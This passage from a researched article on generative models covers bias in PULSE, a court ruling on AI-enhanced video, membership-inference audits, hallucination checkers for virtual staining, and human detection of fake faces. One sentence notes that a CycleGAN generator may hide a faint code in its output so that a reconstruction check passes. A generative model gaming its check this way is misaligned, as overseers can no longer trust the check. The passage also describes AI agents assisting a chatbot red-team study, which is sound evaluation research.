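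The search minimises the downscaling loss, |DS(G(z)) − photograph|, where G(z) is the generated face and DS shrinks it. At the largest scale, PULSE turns a picture of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, so each original pixel becomes 4,096 new ones. Many different faces shrink to the same small picture. For example, a pale face in dim light can give much the same pixels as a darker face in bright light. The loss does not measure identity or race, so a white man's face that matches the pixels scores as well as Obama's.

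After the criticism, Menon and colleagues looked for the reason PULSE turned people white. PULSE keeps its latent codes near the region that StyleGAN used in training, because codes from elsewhere often give unrealistic faces. Neither changing the size of that region nor restarting the search many times made any apparent difference. They also tested PULSE on a more balanced collection, FairFace, where it found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 87% to 90% of faces in each of the other groups. These differences don't explain why people came out white. But the test counted any face that matched the low-resolution input when shrunk, so a Black man turned white would have counted as a success. A better audit would also have compared the perceived race of each result with that of the original.

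PULSE's developers concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces appeared white and 10.1% Black. According to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann instead blamed PULSE's way of choosing a face, and used a different method to get more non-white faces from StyleGAN for the picture of Obama that PULSE had been given.

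A wider argument followed, which Andrey Kurenkov recounts in The Gradient. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, replied that the harms of such systems cannot be reduced to their datasets. LeCun answered that his remark concerned only this case, where the bias clearly came from the data. Fabian Offert questioned the project's design, arguing that the researchers could have demonstrated the method without faces.

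Data and design probably both contributed. StyleGAN's training made white faces far more common among its outputs, and PULSE kept its search close to those outputs to get realistic pictures. Klingemann's result suggests that StyleGAN could generate a better match, but not that PULSE's search could have found it while still guaranteeing a realistic face. Better data could make the results less skewed, but even a generator with perfectly balanced output would have had to fill in details of Obama's face that were missing from a picture of a few hundred pixels.

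Menon and colleagues also chose how to evaluate PULSE. They first tested it on CelebA HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits that was almost 90% white, and it found a match every time. Human raters gave its pictures 3.60 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.74 they gave real photographs. PULSE's pictures scored higher than the real ones on an automatic measure of naturalness. None of these results depended on whether PULSE had produced the right person's face. In a second article in the AI Incident Database, two of the researchers later explained that they had been undergraduates at the time and had chosen StyleGAN for its quality and CelebA because it was the usual benchmark.

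Menon and colleagues responded by adding a discussion of bias and a model card, a short document describing the tool's uses and limits. The card describes PULSE with StyleGAN as purely an art project that makes imaginary people, and includes a warning that the tool cannot identify or reconstruct the person in the original picture.

### Enhanced video in court: State v. Puloka

Four years later, on 29 March 2024, a judge in Washington State refused to let a jury see a video that AI software had sharpened. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting in 2021, and a bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The defence wanted to show a version enhanced with Topaz Video AI, a commercial tool.

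According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the defence's expert, a videographer with no forensic training, did not know what videos the tool had learned from or whether it used generative AI, and agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the tool had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold, changed the shapes and colours of objects, and removed information that analysts normally examine.

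Adding pixels did not by itself make the video unreliable. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but it calculates them from nearby recorded pixels with a published formula, so another analyst can repeat the process and get the same result. The prosecution's expert drew this contrast and said forensic video experts did not know the tool's method.

Washington applies the Frye test to new scientific methods, so the defence had to show that the relevant experts generally accepted the technique. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the judge took those experts to be forensic video analysts, not the film-makers who use such tools. The judge found that the analysts had neither reviewed nor accepted the tool and could not reproduce its results. The judge also found that the video used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model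 'thinks' should be shown", and risked confusing the jury and causing a lengthy dispute about the software.

The testimony established that the tool used machine learning, but not that it used a GAN or any other generative model, so the case is not evidence of what adversarial training does to video. It shows how a court can treat the output of a tool that nobody involved can explain. The judge did not have to identify an invented detail, because the defence had the burden of showing that the method was reliable.

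The jury saw the original recording and convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole. Resch, in *When AI Invents the Pixels* (2025), found no appeal decision reversing the ruling on the video. Resch advises defence lawyers who face similar evidence to ask for the tool's error rates on footage with comparable lighting, resolution and movement. An expert could measure these by degrading clear recordings, enhancing them with the tool and comparing the results with the originals.

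## How can an auditor tell whether outputs reveal the training data?

A generator can copy its training data, although the repeated faces that Arora and Zhang found did not resemble any training picture. Copying matters most when a hospital or company releases generated scans or customer records to avoid releasing real ones, because a copied scan exposes a patient. Even without a copy, someone may be able to work out from the outputs whose records the developer used.

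### How a generator can copy what it never received

A generator can copy training pictures even though only the discriminator receives them. StyleGAN's discriminator received each of its 70,000 training portraits about 360 times. If it starts to score those portraits above other, equally realistic ones, the updates push the generator towards reproducing them.

In theory, training could end with the generator producing only copies of its training data. Each of the 70,000 portraits makes up 1/70,000 of that data, and every other possible face makes up none of it. The ideal discriminator would therefore give any new face a score of 0, however realistic it looked, and the objective reaches its minimum only when the generator produces the 70,000 portraits and nothing else. A generator that produces new faces has not reached this minimum, because real networks are limited in size and give similar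 pictures similar scores, and because developers stop the training before it gets that far.

### Looking for near-copies

A nearest-neighbour check compares outputs directly with the training records:

1. Generate a large batch of outputs.
2. Find the closest training record to each one.
3. Compare that distance with what is normal for records of this kind.
4. Look at the pairs that are unusually close.

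Without step 3, the check mostly finds plain pictures. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes an output at a distance of only 0.06 from its closest training picture. Many other training pictures were about as close, because they all contained blue sky. Another output, which was a copy, was 0.07 from its closest match but more than 0.2 from almost every other training picture. The paper therefore divides each distance by the average distance to 50 similar training pictures.

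The check requires only the model's outputs and its training data. In practice, only the developer and auditors whom the developer trusts with the data can run it.

### Testing whether a record was used

A membership test estimates whether the developer trained on a particular record. The tester gives each candidate record a score that should be higher for records used in training, and classifies those above a threshold as training data. To find out how well this works, the tester needs records whose status is already known. A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores above a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

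Whether someone's data was in a training set can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained its generator only on tuberculosis patients' scans, anyone who can show that a patient's scan was in the set learns that patient's diagnosis. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on membership tests for generative models, also suggests that regulators could use such tests to check whether a company had trained on personal data without a legal basis.

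How well a membership test can work depends on what the tester has:

| Access | How to score a candidate record | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Distance to the closest output in a large batch | Anyone with a released dataset |
| Outputs and control of the latent code | Search for the code whose output comes closest | Customers of a service that allows it |
| The generator's files | The same search, faster and more exact | Anyone who can download the model |
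| The discriminator too | The discriminator's own score | Normally only the developer |

Hayes and colleagues trained a DCGAN on a random tenth of a collection of 13,233 face photographs. They ran the whole collection through its discriminator and took the highest-scoring tenth as their guess at the training set. When the DCGAN had been trained for 250 passes through its data, the guess was entirely correct. To test what the outputs alone reveal, they trained a second GAN on the DCGAN's outputs and scored the photographs with the second GAN's discriminator. About 40% of that guess was correct, compared with 10% for a random guess.

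In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019) set out the levels of access in the table and tested them on several GANs. Using outputs alone, they reached an AUC above 0.95 against two GANs trained on up to 512 celebrity portraits, but the test became weaker as the training set grew. Some pictures are easy for any generator to approximate, so they improved the test by subtracting the distance that a reference GAN, trained on other data, achieved for the same record.

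The discriminator is the most revealing part of the model because it is trained to separate the training data from everything else. Publishing its checkpoints would help auditors, but would also give everyone the best available test of whether a particular example was in the training data. A developer could instead keep the checkpoints and show them only to auditors.

### Faces that match real people

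A generator can reveal a person in its training data without copying any photograph. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *This Person (Probably) Exists* with a face-recognition network. They trained StyleGAN on photographs of a known group of people and trained the recognition network on different photographs of 8,631 people, including everyone in that group. They then generated about 17,000 faces, an average of two per person, and had the network assign each face to the person it most resembled. Anyone assigned more than about 20 faces, ten times the average, was suspected of being in StyleGAN's training data.

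| People in the training set | Suspects who were in it | Expected from guessing | Training people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.6% | 0.35% | 56.7% |
| 111 | 69.5% | 1.3% | 36.9% |
| 220 | 75.5% | 2.5% | 16.8% |
| 440 | 42.9% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 880 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 0.3% |

With 111 people in the training set, these percentages correspond to 59 suspects, 41 of them correct. With 880 people, the test was close to guessing. But people who appeared much more often than others were still at risk in a large group. When Webster and colleagues trained StyleGAN on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and another 80 with 300 each, 56% of the suspects belonged to the 80, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

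Even the balanced training sets had about 360 photographs per person, so these results may not apply to collections with only one or two each. Webster and colleagues also found that the test kept getting more precise after about 17,000 training steps, although the FID had stopped improving, so training past that point reduced privacy with no measured gain.

Later studies of the same problem show that a test can easily raise a false alarm. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Shahreza and Marcel (2024) searched for the closest training face to each picture in six synthetic face datasets, made with either GANs or diffusion models, and reported leakage in all of them. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of search to nine datasets and included collections that the generators had never used. The search flagged essentially every synthetic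 face when the comparison collection was CASIA-WebFace, whether or not the generator had trained on that collection.

The size of the collection probably explains much of this. Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers would match by mistake. CASIA-WebFace holds 494,000 photographs, so a single generated face would match nearly 500 of them at that rate. The choice of recognition network also mattered. When one dataset was compared with CelebA, one network flagged 0.3% of the faces and another flagged 97.4%.

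The replacement measure from Borsukiewicz and colleagues uses five networks together. A score of 50 means that synthetic people are about as close to their nearest real person as real people are to each other, and a higher score suggests leakage. Two datasets made with versions of StyleGAN2 scored 68.5 and 57.1 against their own training data. The same datasets scored below 30 when the researchers compared single pictures instead of each person's average features, so an auditor who looked only for copied photographs would have passed both.

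CemiFace, a dataset made with a diffusion model, had the highest score, 93.3. Five of the 55 pictures of each supposedly invented person were copies of real photographs. Without those copies, the score was still 89.

### Are GANs safer than diffusion models?

Carlini and colleagues generated about a million images from each of seven public models trained on the 50,000 small pictures of CIFAR-10, and counted how many training pictures the models nearly copied. StyleGAN-ADA, the best of the five GANs, reproduced 150. The other GANs reproduced 49 to 95, and the two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301. In a separate membership test, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 pictures not used in training, they identified about 50% of a diffusion model's training pictures and less than 30% of a GAN's, even with access to the GAN's discriminator.

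One plausible reason is that diffusion models, unlike GANs, learn by reconstructing training pictures. But some pictures are also evidently more at risk than others, whichever type of model is used. Carlini and colleagues trained their own StyleGAN on half of the pictures, and it memorised 361. Their own diffusion model had memorised 1,280, including 244 of those 361, when chance would predict an overlap of about ten. The comparison used pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so it doesn't settle the question for large portraits or scans.

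*Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes an international contest that tried a membership test on lung scans. The organisers gave teams 10,000 scan slices generated by a GAN and 6,400 real slices labelled as used or unused in its training, then asked them to classify 2,140 more real slices. Every reported entry got between 46% and 50% right, no better than guessing. The organisers suggest that this GAN may have left no easily detectable traces of individual slices.

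That is possible, but the tests may also have been too weak. The teams had only outputs to work with, and one team ignored them and trained a classifier on the labelled real slices alone. The classifier scored 0.91 during development, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but slightly below 0 on the final slices. A classifier trained without the generator's outputs cannot detect a leak in them, so the 0.91 must have come from something else in the data. An auditor should therefore try a membership test on fresh records before trusting its results.

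Another part of the contest had the opposite problem. The organisers matched each of 5,000 generated slices to the most similar of 149 training patients, then calculated the share of patients matched at least once. Most entries scored above 0.90, which Andrei and colleagues interpret as near-complete leakage of patients' identities. But every slice had to be matched to a patient, and there were about 34 slices per patient, so a generator that had never processed these patients' scans might score almost as high. Repeating the matching with 149 patients whose scans were not used in training would show how much of the score was leakage.

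### Synthetic records and the distance to the closest record

Many organisations generate synthetic tables of patients or customers and share them in place of the real ones. To show that these tables are private, they often rely on distance to closest record (DCR), a nearest-neighbour check for tables. In the usual version, the developer sets aside some real records before training, then measures how far each synthetic record and each set-aside record is from its nearest training record. The synthetic data passes if the 5th percentile of its distances is no smaller than that of the set-aside records. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, name Mostly AI and Syntho among the companies that use such tests to support privacy claims.

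A dataset can pass this test and still leak. In the invented table below, the distance is the number of fields that differ:

| Record | Country | Job | Education | Status | Distance to closest training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | Netherlands | Nurse | Degree | Married | |
| Training B | US | Driver | School | Single | |
| Training C | US | Teacher | Degree | Married | |
| Set aside 1 | US | Driver | Degree | Single | 1 |
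| Set aside 2 | US | Teacher | School | Single | 1 |
| Synthetic 1 | Netherlands | Driver | School | Married | 2 |
| Synthetic 2 | US | Teacher | School | Married | 1 |

The synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the set-aside ones, so the dataset passes. But if a reader knows that only one Dutch person could have been in the training data, Synthetic 1 reveals that this person was in it, even though that record has the largest distance in the table.

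In a well-known sample of American census data, only one person has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. Yao and colleagues trained CTGAN, a GAN for tables, on data with and without this person. The value appeared in 92% of the generated datasets when the person was included and in none when the person was left out. A membership test for the record reached an AUC of 0.94, even though every dataset had passed the distance to closest record (DCR) test. The discriminator may have contributed little to this leak, since a generator that builds its list of countries from the training data cannot produce one that isn't there.

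The problem affected far more than one record. Yao and colleagues combined three generators with three datasets, and in seven of the nine combinations every synthetic dataset passed the distance tests. For one of these seven, which used a statistical model rather than a GAN, they ran a membership test on all 1,000 training records. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200. Where some datasets failed the distance tests, the membership test worked as well on the datasets that passed as on those that failed. Two diffusion models gave similar results.

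These membership tests assume an attacker who already has the target's full record and a large sample of similar people, and can train the same kind of generator. Few real attackers have all of that, but a company that calls its data anonymous is promising protection against those who do. The computation required is a more practical obstacle. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 models to build the test for a single record and used another 1,000 to evaluate it. *ReMIA* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs less computation.

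DCR can also raise false alarms. If a table records only sex and ten age bands, there are 20 possible records, and nearly every synthetic one will match a real one exactly. Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021) made this point in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, while still recommending the measure. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) adds that a close match is harmless if it would have occurred without the person's record, and that an average over everyone cannot protect the individuals most at risk.

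Researchers have continued to use DCR since Yao and colleagues criticised it. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) infers "strong privacy behaviour" from the absence of distances near zero, but that absence rules out little more than exact copies. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) corrects for the sizes of the real datasets. If 90% of the real records were used for training, 90% of synthetic records should have their nearest neighbour among them by chance, and only the excess counts as risk. This is a fairer comparison, but it would still miss the Dutch record.

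### What a clean result allows a data holder to claim

If a nearest-neighbour check finds no near-copies, a data holder can claim that result for a stated number of outputs and a stated measure of distance. The number of outputs matters because a small sample can miss rare copies. If StyleGAN-ADA's 150 copies each appeared once among the million images, a check of 1,000 images would have had only about a 14% chance of including any of them. Finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

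If a membership test finds no leak, the auditor can claim only that this test, with this access, did no better than guessing on the records tried. The result is much stronger evidence against leakage if the same test succeeds on a generator known to leak, such as one trained on a few hundred records. Borsukiewicz and colleagues did something similar when they mixed real photographs into a synthetic dataset and confirmed that their score rose in proportion. Without such a control, an auditor can't tell whether the generator is safe or the test is weak. Webster and colleagues make the same point about their own method, writing that "entirely ruling out overfitting is much more challenging than detecting it".

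Neither result justifies calling the data anonymous, because someone may develop a better test and the people most at risk may not have been among those tested. A broader claim requires a guarantee from the training method. With differential privacy, developers limit each record's influence and add noise to the updates, so that including or omitting one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Chen and colleagues could preserve the quality of their GAN's faces only with an ε above 10 billion. That guarantees nothing in practice, although the noise did make their membership tests less successful.

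One team in the 2026 contest did better with a model trained without a discriminator, reaching an ε of 5.64 with no loss of image quality. Such a guarantee normally limits how much one training item can change the probability of any output, in this case to a factor of about 280. The 149 patients supplied about 67 slices each, so the protection for a whole patient would be much weaker.

Any claim based on testing also depends on what the data holder releases later. A hospital that tested only its synthetic scans would have to test again before publishing the generator, because Chen and colleagues' membership tests worked better with access to the generator's files than with outputs alone.

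## Can human reviewers catch a bad output?

Tests for variety and copying measure thousands of outputs together, but a doctor reading a generated image needs to know whether that one image is right. Having a person check each output protects only against errors that the person can see.

### Staining tissue without dye

A pathologist diagnoses cancer and many other diseases by examining a thin slice of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory first stains the slice, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Staining is slow and costly, and one stain rarely shows everything the pathologist needs for a diagnosis.

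Virtual staining replaces the dyes with a model. In one common version, a microscope records the faint natural glow of unstained tissue, called autofluorescence, and a generator turns that image into one that looks chemically stained. Most such models are GANs, according to *Detecting Hallucinations in Virtual Histology with Neural Precursors* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024). Developers typically use Pix2Pix when they have matched pairs of images and CycleGAN when they don't.

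The discriminator rewards tissue that looks plausible, so these models can add or remove cells much as Cohen and colleagues' scan translators added and removed tumours. An invented tumour cell could lead to a cancer diagnosis from a harmless sample. Invented dividing cells could make a real tumour look more aggressive, and invented immune cells could change which treatment a doctor expects to work. An expert would notice blur, folds or patchy colour, but a realistic cell in a plausible place has no such visible flaw.

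A chemical stain of the same slice would show whether the output is wrong, but in normal use there isn't one, because people use the model to avoid staining.

### An automatic checker

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, present a checker called AQuA that works without the chemical stain. (Huang and colleagues published a revised version in 2025.) It needs a second network that does the reverse of virtual staining and turns a stained image back into an autofluorescence image. The check then goes as follows:

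1. Generate a stained image from the autofluorescence image.
2. Turn the result back into an autofluorescence image.
3. Repeat, for five cycles in all.
4. Give the whole sequence to a group of classifiers and average their scores.
5. Accept or reject the stained image by comparing the average with a threshold.

Small errors grow with each cycle, which makes them easier to detect. AQuA was clearly less accurate when Huang and colleagues left out the repeated cycles. The whole check takes one or two seconds per image.

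Converting an image and then converting it back can be a poor test of CycleGAN, because the first generator may hide a faint code in its output that the second uses to reconstruct the original. Huang and colleagues trained their staining model on matched pairs, so training probably rewarded such a code less. A laboratory that applied AQuA to a CycleGAN, using the CycleGAN's own reverse generator, would have more reason to worry about this.

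AQuA correctly classified 99.8% of about 2,100 kidney tissue images, and a version trained for lung tissue correctly classified 97.8% of about 2,400 lung images. Simple measures of pixel similarity did much worse on both, even though they used the chemical stain for comparison.

### AQuA and three pathologists

Three board-certified pathologists then judged kidney images without seeing the chemical stain or knowing which model had made each image. They scored the staining of the nuclei, the cytoplasm (the rest of the cell) and the space between cells from 1 to 4, and an average above 2 counted as acceptable. The comparison used the 127 images on which they reached a consensus, 66 from good staining models and 61 from poor ones.

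AQuA accepted all 66 images in the first group and rejected all 61 from poor models. The pathologists agreed with 98.5% of its decisions on the first group, but they also accepted some of the images from poor models. Huang and colleagues describe examples that the pathologists considered ready for diagnosis, including two images of kidney tissue with several nuclei missing and one of lung tissue, from a similar test, in which some cells were too faint.

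The reviewers' mistake is understandable because they had to judge whether the staining looked good, and the nuclei that remained may have looked well stained. Nothing in the image showed that other nuclei in the tissue were missing from it, so inspecting it more carefully would probably not have helped much.

The pathologists did better than AQuA on one image, which they rejected and AQuA accepted. It showed a patch of lung filled with red blood cells and a few immune cells. Such patches were rare in AQuA's training data, but the pathologists knew them from their work.

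### What the test measured

Huang and colleagues call AQuA's performance "super-human", but that depends on what counts as a bad image. They labelled images by which version of a staining model produced them, rather than by marking false cells in each image. All images from versions saved early in training, when the model's errors were still large, counted as poor, and all images from later versions counted as good.

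Oh and colleagues object to this way of testing a checker because well-trained models hallucinate too, only less often. AQuA accepted all 66 "good" images, so if three of them contained an invented cell, it would have missed all three and still scored 100%. Some images from the poor models may also have been sound, in which case the pathologists were right to accept them. And since AQuA trained on images from the same kind of early versions, it may partly have learned to recognise the texture of an unfinished model's output.

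There is evidence that AQuA learned something broader, because it also rejected every image from a model that Huang and colleagues had trained on too little data, a fault absent from its own training. They then used the average score over several images to judge whole models, and correctly sorted 20 good models, 20 stopped early and 20 trained on too little data. This fits the labels much better, since the labels describe models, not images. The results are therefore strong evidence that AQuA can detect when a laboratory's staining model is bad, but weaker evidence that it can find the one false image in a thousand from a good model, which is what a patient would care about.

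Using only images with a consensus also removed the cases that divided the pathologists, where a second opinion may matter most. The same team built the staining models, decided which were poor, trained AQuA and ran the comparison. An independent test would need images from a finished model, each compared with its chemical stain.

Even comparing a generated image with the real stain is difficult. Oh and colleagues scored images with three standard measures of similarity to the real stain and found that the resulting rankings agreed only moderately. A pathologist could judge the differences that matter medically, but the researchers rejected this option for their large study because of the cost and because pathologists' judgements vary.

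### Who oversees the checker?

Whether AQuA accepts an image depends on its threshold. Huang and colleagues chose 0.5253 for kidney tissue because AQuA caught every poor image in a separate validation set at that value. For lung tissue they used 0.6263. A laboratory would presumably need a new threshold for other organs, and perhaps after changing its microscope or staining model.

Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false images to risk accepting in order to avoid rejecting sound ones. On the lung images, AQuA caught 99.5% of the poor ones, so most of its 50 or so errors must have been rejections of images from good models. It must have rejected at least 2% of those images. If a laboratory made 10,000 lung images, of which 10 contained a serious hallucination, AQuA might reject all 10, but it would also reject about 200 sound ones.

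A pathologist who reviews the 210 rejected images by eye could still miss the most dangerous ones, because they look fine. After approving a long run of false alarms, the pathologist would also have good reason to expect the next rejection to be another. The laboratory could instead stain all 210 slices chemically, which would give a real answer and still save most of the work. It could also move the threshold to reject fewer images, but that would be a decision about patients' safety, even if it looked like a technical adjustment.

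Oh and colleagues suggest a way to compare checkers without first choosing a threshold. Rank the images by the checker's confidence, discard the least trusted ones, and measure how closely the rest match the real stain. Averaging this over every possible cut-off gives a quality score Q for the checker, which they rescale as

(Q of the checker − Q of random rejection) / (Q of perfect rejection − Q of random rejection)

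A checker that rejects at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. By this measure, hallucinations were not necessarily easiest to detect in the staining models that hallucinated least. A laboratory that bought the most accurate model could therefore have fewer errors but detect the remaining ones less reliably.

Their own checker compares the generator's internal activity with the activity for training images that came out well. It adds almost no time but requires the model's files and at least some pairs of generated and chemically stained images.

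Unusual tissue is a poor guide to which images pathologists need to check, so sending them only unusual samples to save time could miss hallucinations. When Oh and colleagues tested one staining model on tissue unlike its training data, the average similarity to the real stain fell only from 0.464 to 0.435. Hallucinations also occurred on ordinary samples, and even on images from the training set.

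### Can people recognise a generated face?

Much more research exists on faces. In these studies, people decide whether a face is real, whereas a reviewer of a generator's output already knows that the picture is generated. But both tasks depend on noticing visible faults, so the results show how much a reviewer can expect to see.

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested people on faces from StyleGAN2. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* reports that people could hardly distinguish these faces from real ones and trusted them more. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A group that received training and feedback reached 59%, according to *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025).

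Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used the newer StyleGAN3. They compared ordinary viewers with super-recognisers, people who score far above average on tests of recognising faces. Some of them had about five minutes of training, in which they saw six generated faces with the faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and practised on ten faces with feedback. In one experiment people judged single faces. In another they saw a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick the generated one. Each figure comes from a different group of people:

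| Viewers | Single generated faces spotted | Correct choices between two faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | 42% |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 64% |

Untrained ordinary viewers did worse than guessing. Given a photograph and a generated face, they usually chose the photograph as the fake.

The first column can mislead, because someone who called every face fake would spot 100% of the generated ones. Gray and colleagues therefore also calculated sensitivity, or d′:

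d′ = z(share of generated faces called fake) − z(share of real faces called fake)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. Ordinary viewers scored −0.07 after training, so the training had only brought them up to chance. Super-recognisers scored 0.74 after training. They spotted 64% of the generated faces, which implies that they also called roughly 35% of the real faces fake.

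Training can make people more suspicious without making them much more accurate. Rehman and colleagues showed 184 people 32 pictures, with either training or a coffee break halfway through. After training, people recognised more of the GAN faces (63%, up from 25%) but fewer of the real ones (63%, down from 78%). Their overall accuracy rose from 67% to 71%, which was not significantly better than the coffee group's 68%. Each person saw only four GAN faces before the break and four after it, so the exact figures are uncertain.

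Half of the pictures in that study were fake, which makes the training look more helpful than it would be where fakes are rarer. If the same people reviewed a collection in which GAN faces were the only fakes, the training would make them less accurate overall unless those faces made up more than about 28% of the collection. The training might still be worthwhile if missing a fake is much worse than judging a real photo to be fake.

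The training also relies on faults that better generators may not leave. Gray and colleagues think their viewers did worse than those in earlier studies because StyleGAN3's faces are more realistic than StyleGAN2's, and they expect such training to become less effective. They did not test how long the benefit lasts, but they cite another training study in which it lasted at least 20 days.

Results for other generators are mixed. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people on faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and on cloned voices. People judged 65% of the faces correctly after seeing each for less than three seconds, and they did not find the generated faces more real than the photographs. This study and the one by Rehman and colleagues each tested only one diffusion system, so they do not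 show that diffusion faces are easy to spot in general. People can still miss a generated face when they know the person, according to *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, which reports on celebrities' faces made with ChatGPT and DALL·E.

Ivory and colleagues found that accuracy for voices was only 54%. People who were good with faces were hardly better than others with voices, so an organisation would have to test reviewers separately for each. Confidence was a slightly useful guide to accuracy for faces, but with voices people tended to be a little more confident when they were wrong. Sending a second reviewer only the recordings the first reviewer was unsure about would therefore miss many errors.

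All these people knew that some of the material was fake. Someone scrolling through profile pictures at work may not be looking for fakes, and would probably notice fewer.

Careful checking also takes time. Trained super-recognisers needed about 4.3 seconds per face, nearly twice as long as untrained ones. The company in the opening example gave its moderator four hours to review ten thousand portraits. At that speed, the review would take about twelve hours without a break.

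### When reviewers rely on the software

Software can reduce this workload by marking what deserves attention, but reviewers may then accept its judgement in place of their own. *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* provides slight evidence of this. In that study, 63.2% of participants mistook AI-enhanced pictures of patients for real ones. Participants who put more trust in answers from AI were worse at telling the difference. This is only a correlation, and it concerns trust in AI generally, not reliance on a particular checker.

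Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) measured reliance more directly in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, though with a language model rather than a GAN. In February 2026, they asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, such as dangerous advice or invented product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents. One agent suggested messages to try, another pointed out possible failures in the conversation, and the third drafted the report.

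With the agents, the average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried 3.3 approaches on average instead of 2.5. But the students decided what counted as a success after seeing what an agent had labeled a failure. The chatbot may have failed more often, or the students may have become more willing to call something a failure. Independent experts could have settled this by judging the conversations without knowing which ones involved the agents.

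The students submitted 150 of the agents' 160 drafted reports without editing them. When the second agent reported a failure, the students gave it the same category as the agent 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when working with AI.

This is only partial evidence of over-reliance. The agent reported failures in 275 of 310 exchanges, but the students counted only 51 as successful attacks. They evidently disagreed with many of its warnings, even if they left its labels in place. High agreement on a form may therefore be weak evidence of what a reviewer believed, which is a problem for anyone who later relies on the form as proof of human review.

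The help with ideas seems to have left students freer to use their own judgement. They could use, change or ignore the suggested messages, and 21 of the 71 used none. But six said the suggestions steered them, for example by leading them to write their own messages in a similar style. The agents and the chatbot also ran on versions of the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared some blind spots.

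Park and colleagues then interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems. The professionals wanted to test the auditing agents as well as the chatbot, and to repeat a successful attack after the developer had fixed the problem. One said the job had become to "manage the red teaming agents", the software that looks for failures. Their concern about testing the auditor applies equally to AQuA. If the share of rejected images falls from one month to the next, the staining model may have improved, or someone may have updated the checker or moved its threshold. To tell which, a laboratory could run the same set of chemically verified images through every version of the checker.

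### When human review adds information

Suppose that a checker misses 10 of every 100 bad images and a pathologist working by eye misses 40. What gets through depends on how the laboratory combines their judgements:

| Arrangement | Bad images that get through |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 10 |
| Pathologist approves whatever the checker accepts | 10 |
| Pathologist judges every image by eye and has the final say | 40 |
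| Either can reject an image, and their errors are unrelated | 4 |

Giving the pathologist the final say is the worst arrangement here, even though it sounds like the strongest form of human oversight. The pathologist would restore 36 bad images that the checker had correctly rejected. Letting either of them reject an image works best, although it also means rejecting more sound images. The estimate that only 4 bad images would get past both is optimistic if both tend to miss the same subtle errors.

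The pathologist has to contribute something the checker lacks. For example, the pathologists recognised the patch of red blood cells, a kind of tissue AQuA had rarely encountered. A reviewer may also know that an image doesn't fit the patient's symptoms or other test results. To keep this judgement independent, a laboratory could have the pathologist record a verdict before seeing the checker's score. The reviewer also needs enough time, and the authority to reject an image or stop using the model.

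For errors that leave no visible trace, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the image. Virtual staining leaves the tissue intact, so the laboratory can get this evidence by staining the slice afterwards. If it did this for 300 randomly chosen slices and a pathologist found no important difference in any of them, the laboratory could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its images had one. The sample should include images the checker accepted, since checking only the rejected ones would not reveal the errors it missed.

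## Can an output be traced to the model that made it?

A laboratory that uses virtual staining knows which model made each of its images, but someone who finds a suspicious portrait online usually doesn't. They may want to know whether an AI system made it, which model that was, and who used the model. Identifying the user matters most for accountability, because a court can't question the anonymous hobbyist in the opening example until somebody identifies them.

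Tracing an output to a model may not identify the person who used the model. Anyone can download StyleGAN's files, for example, so proof that StyleGAN made a portrait would not show who generated it.

### Patterns that generators leave by accident

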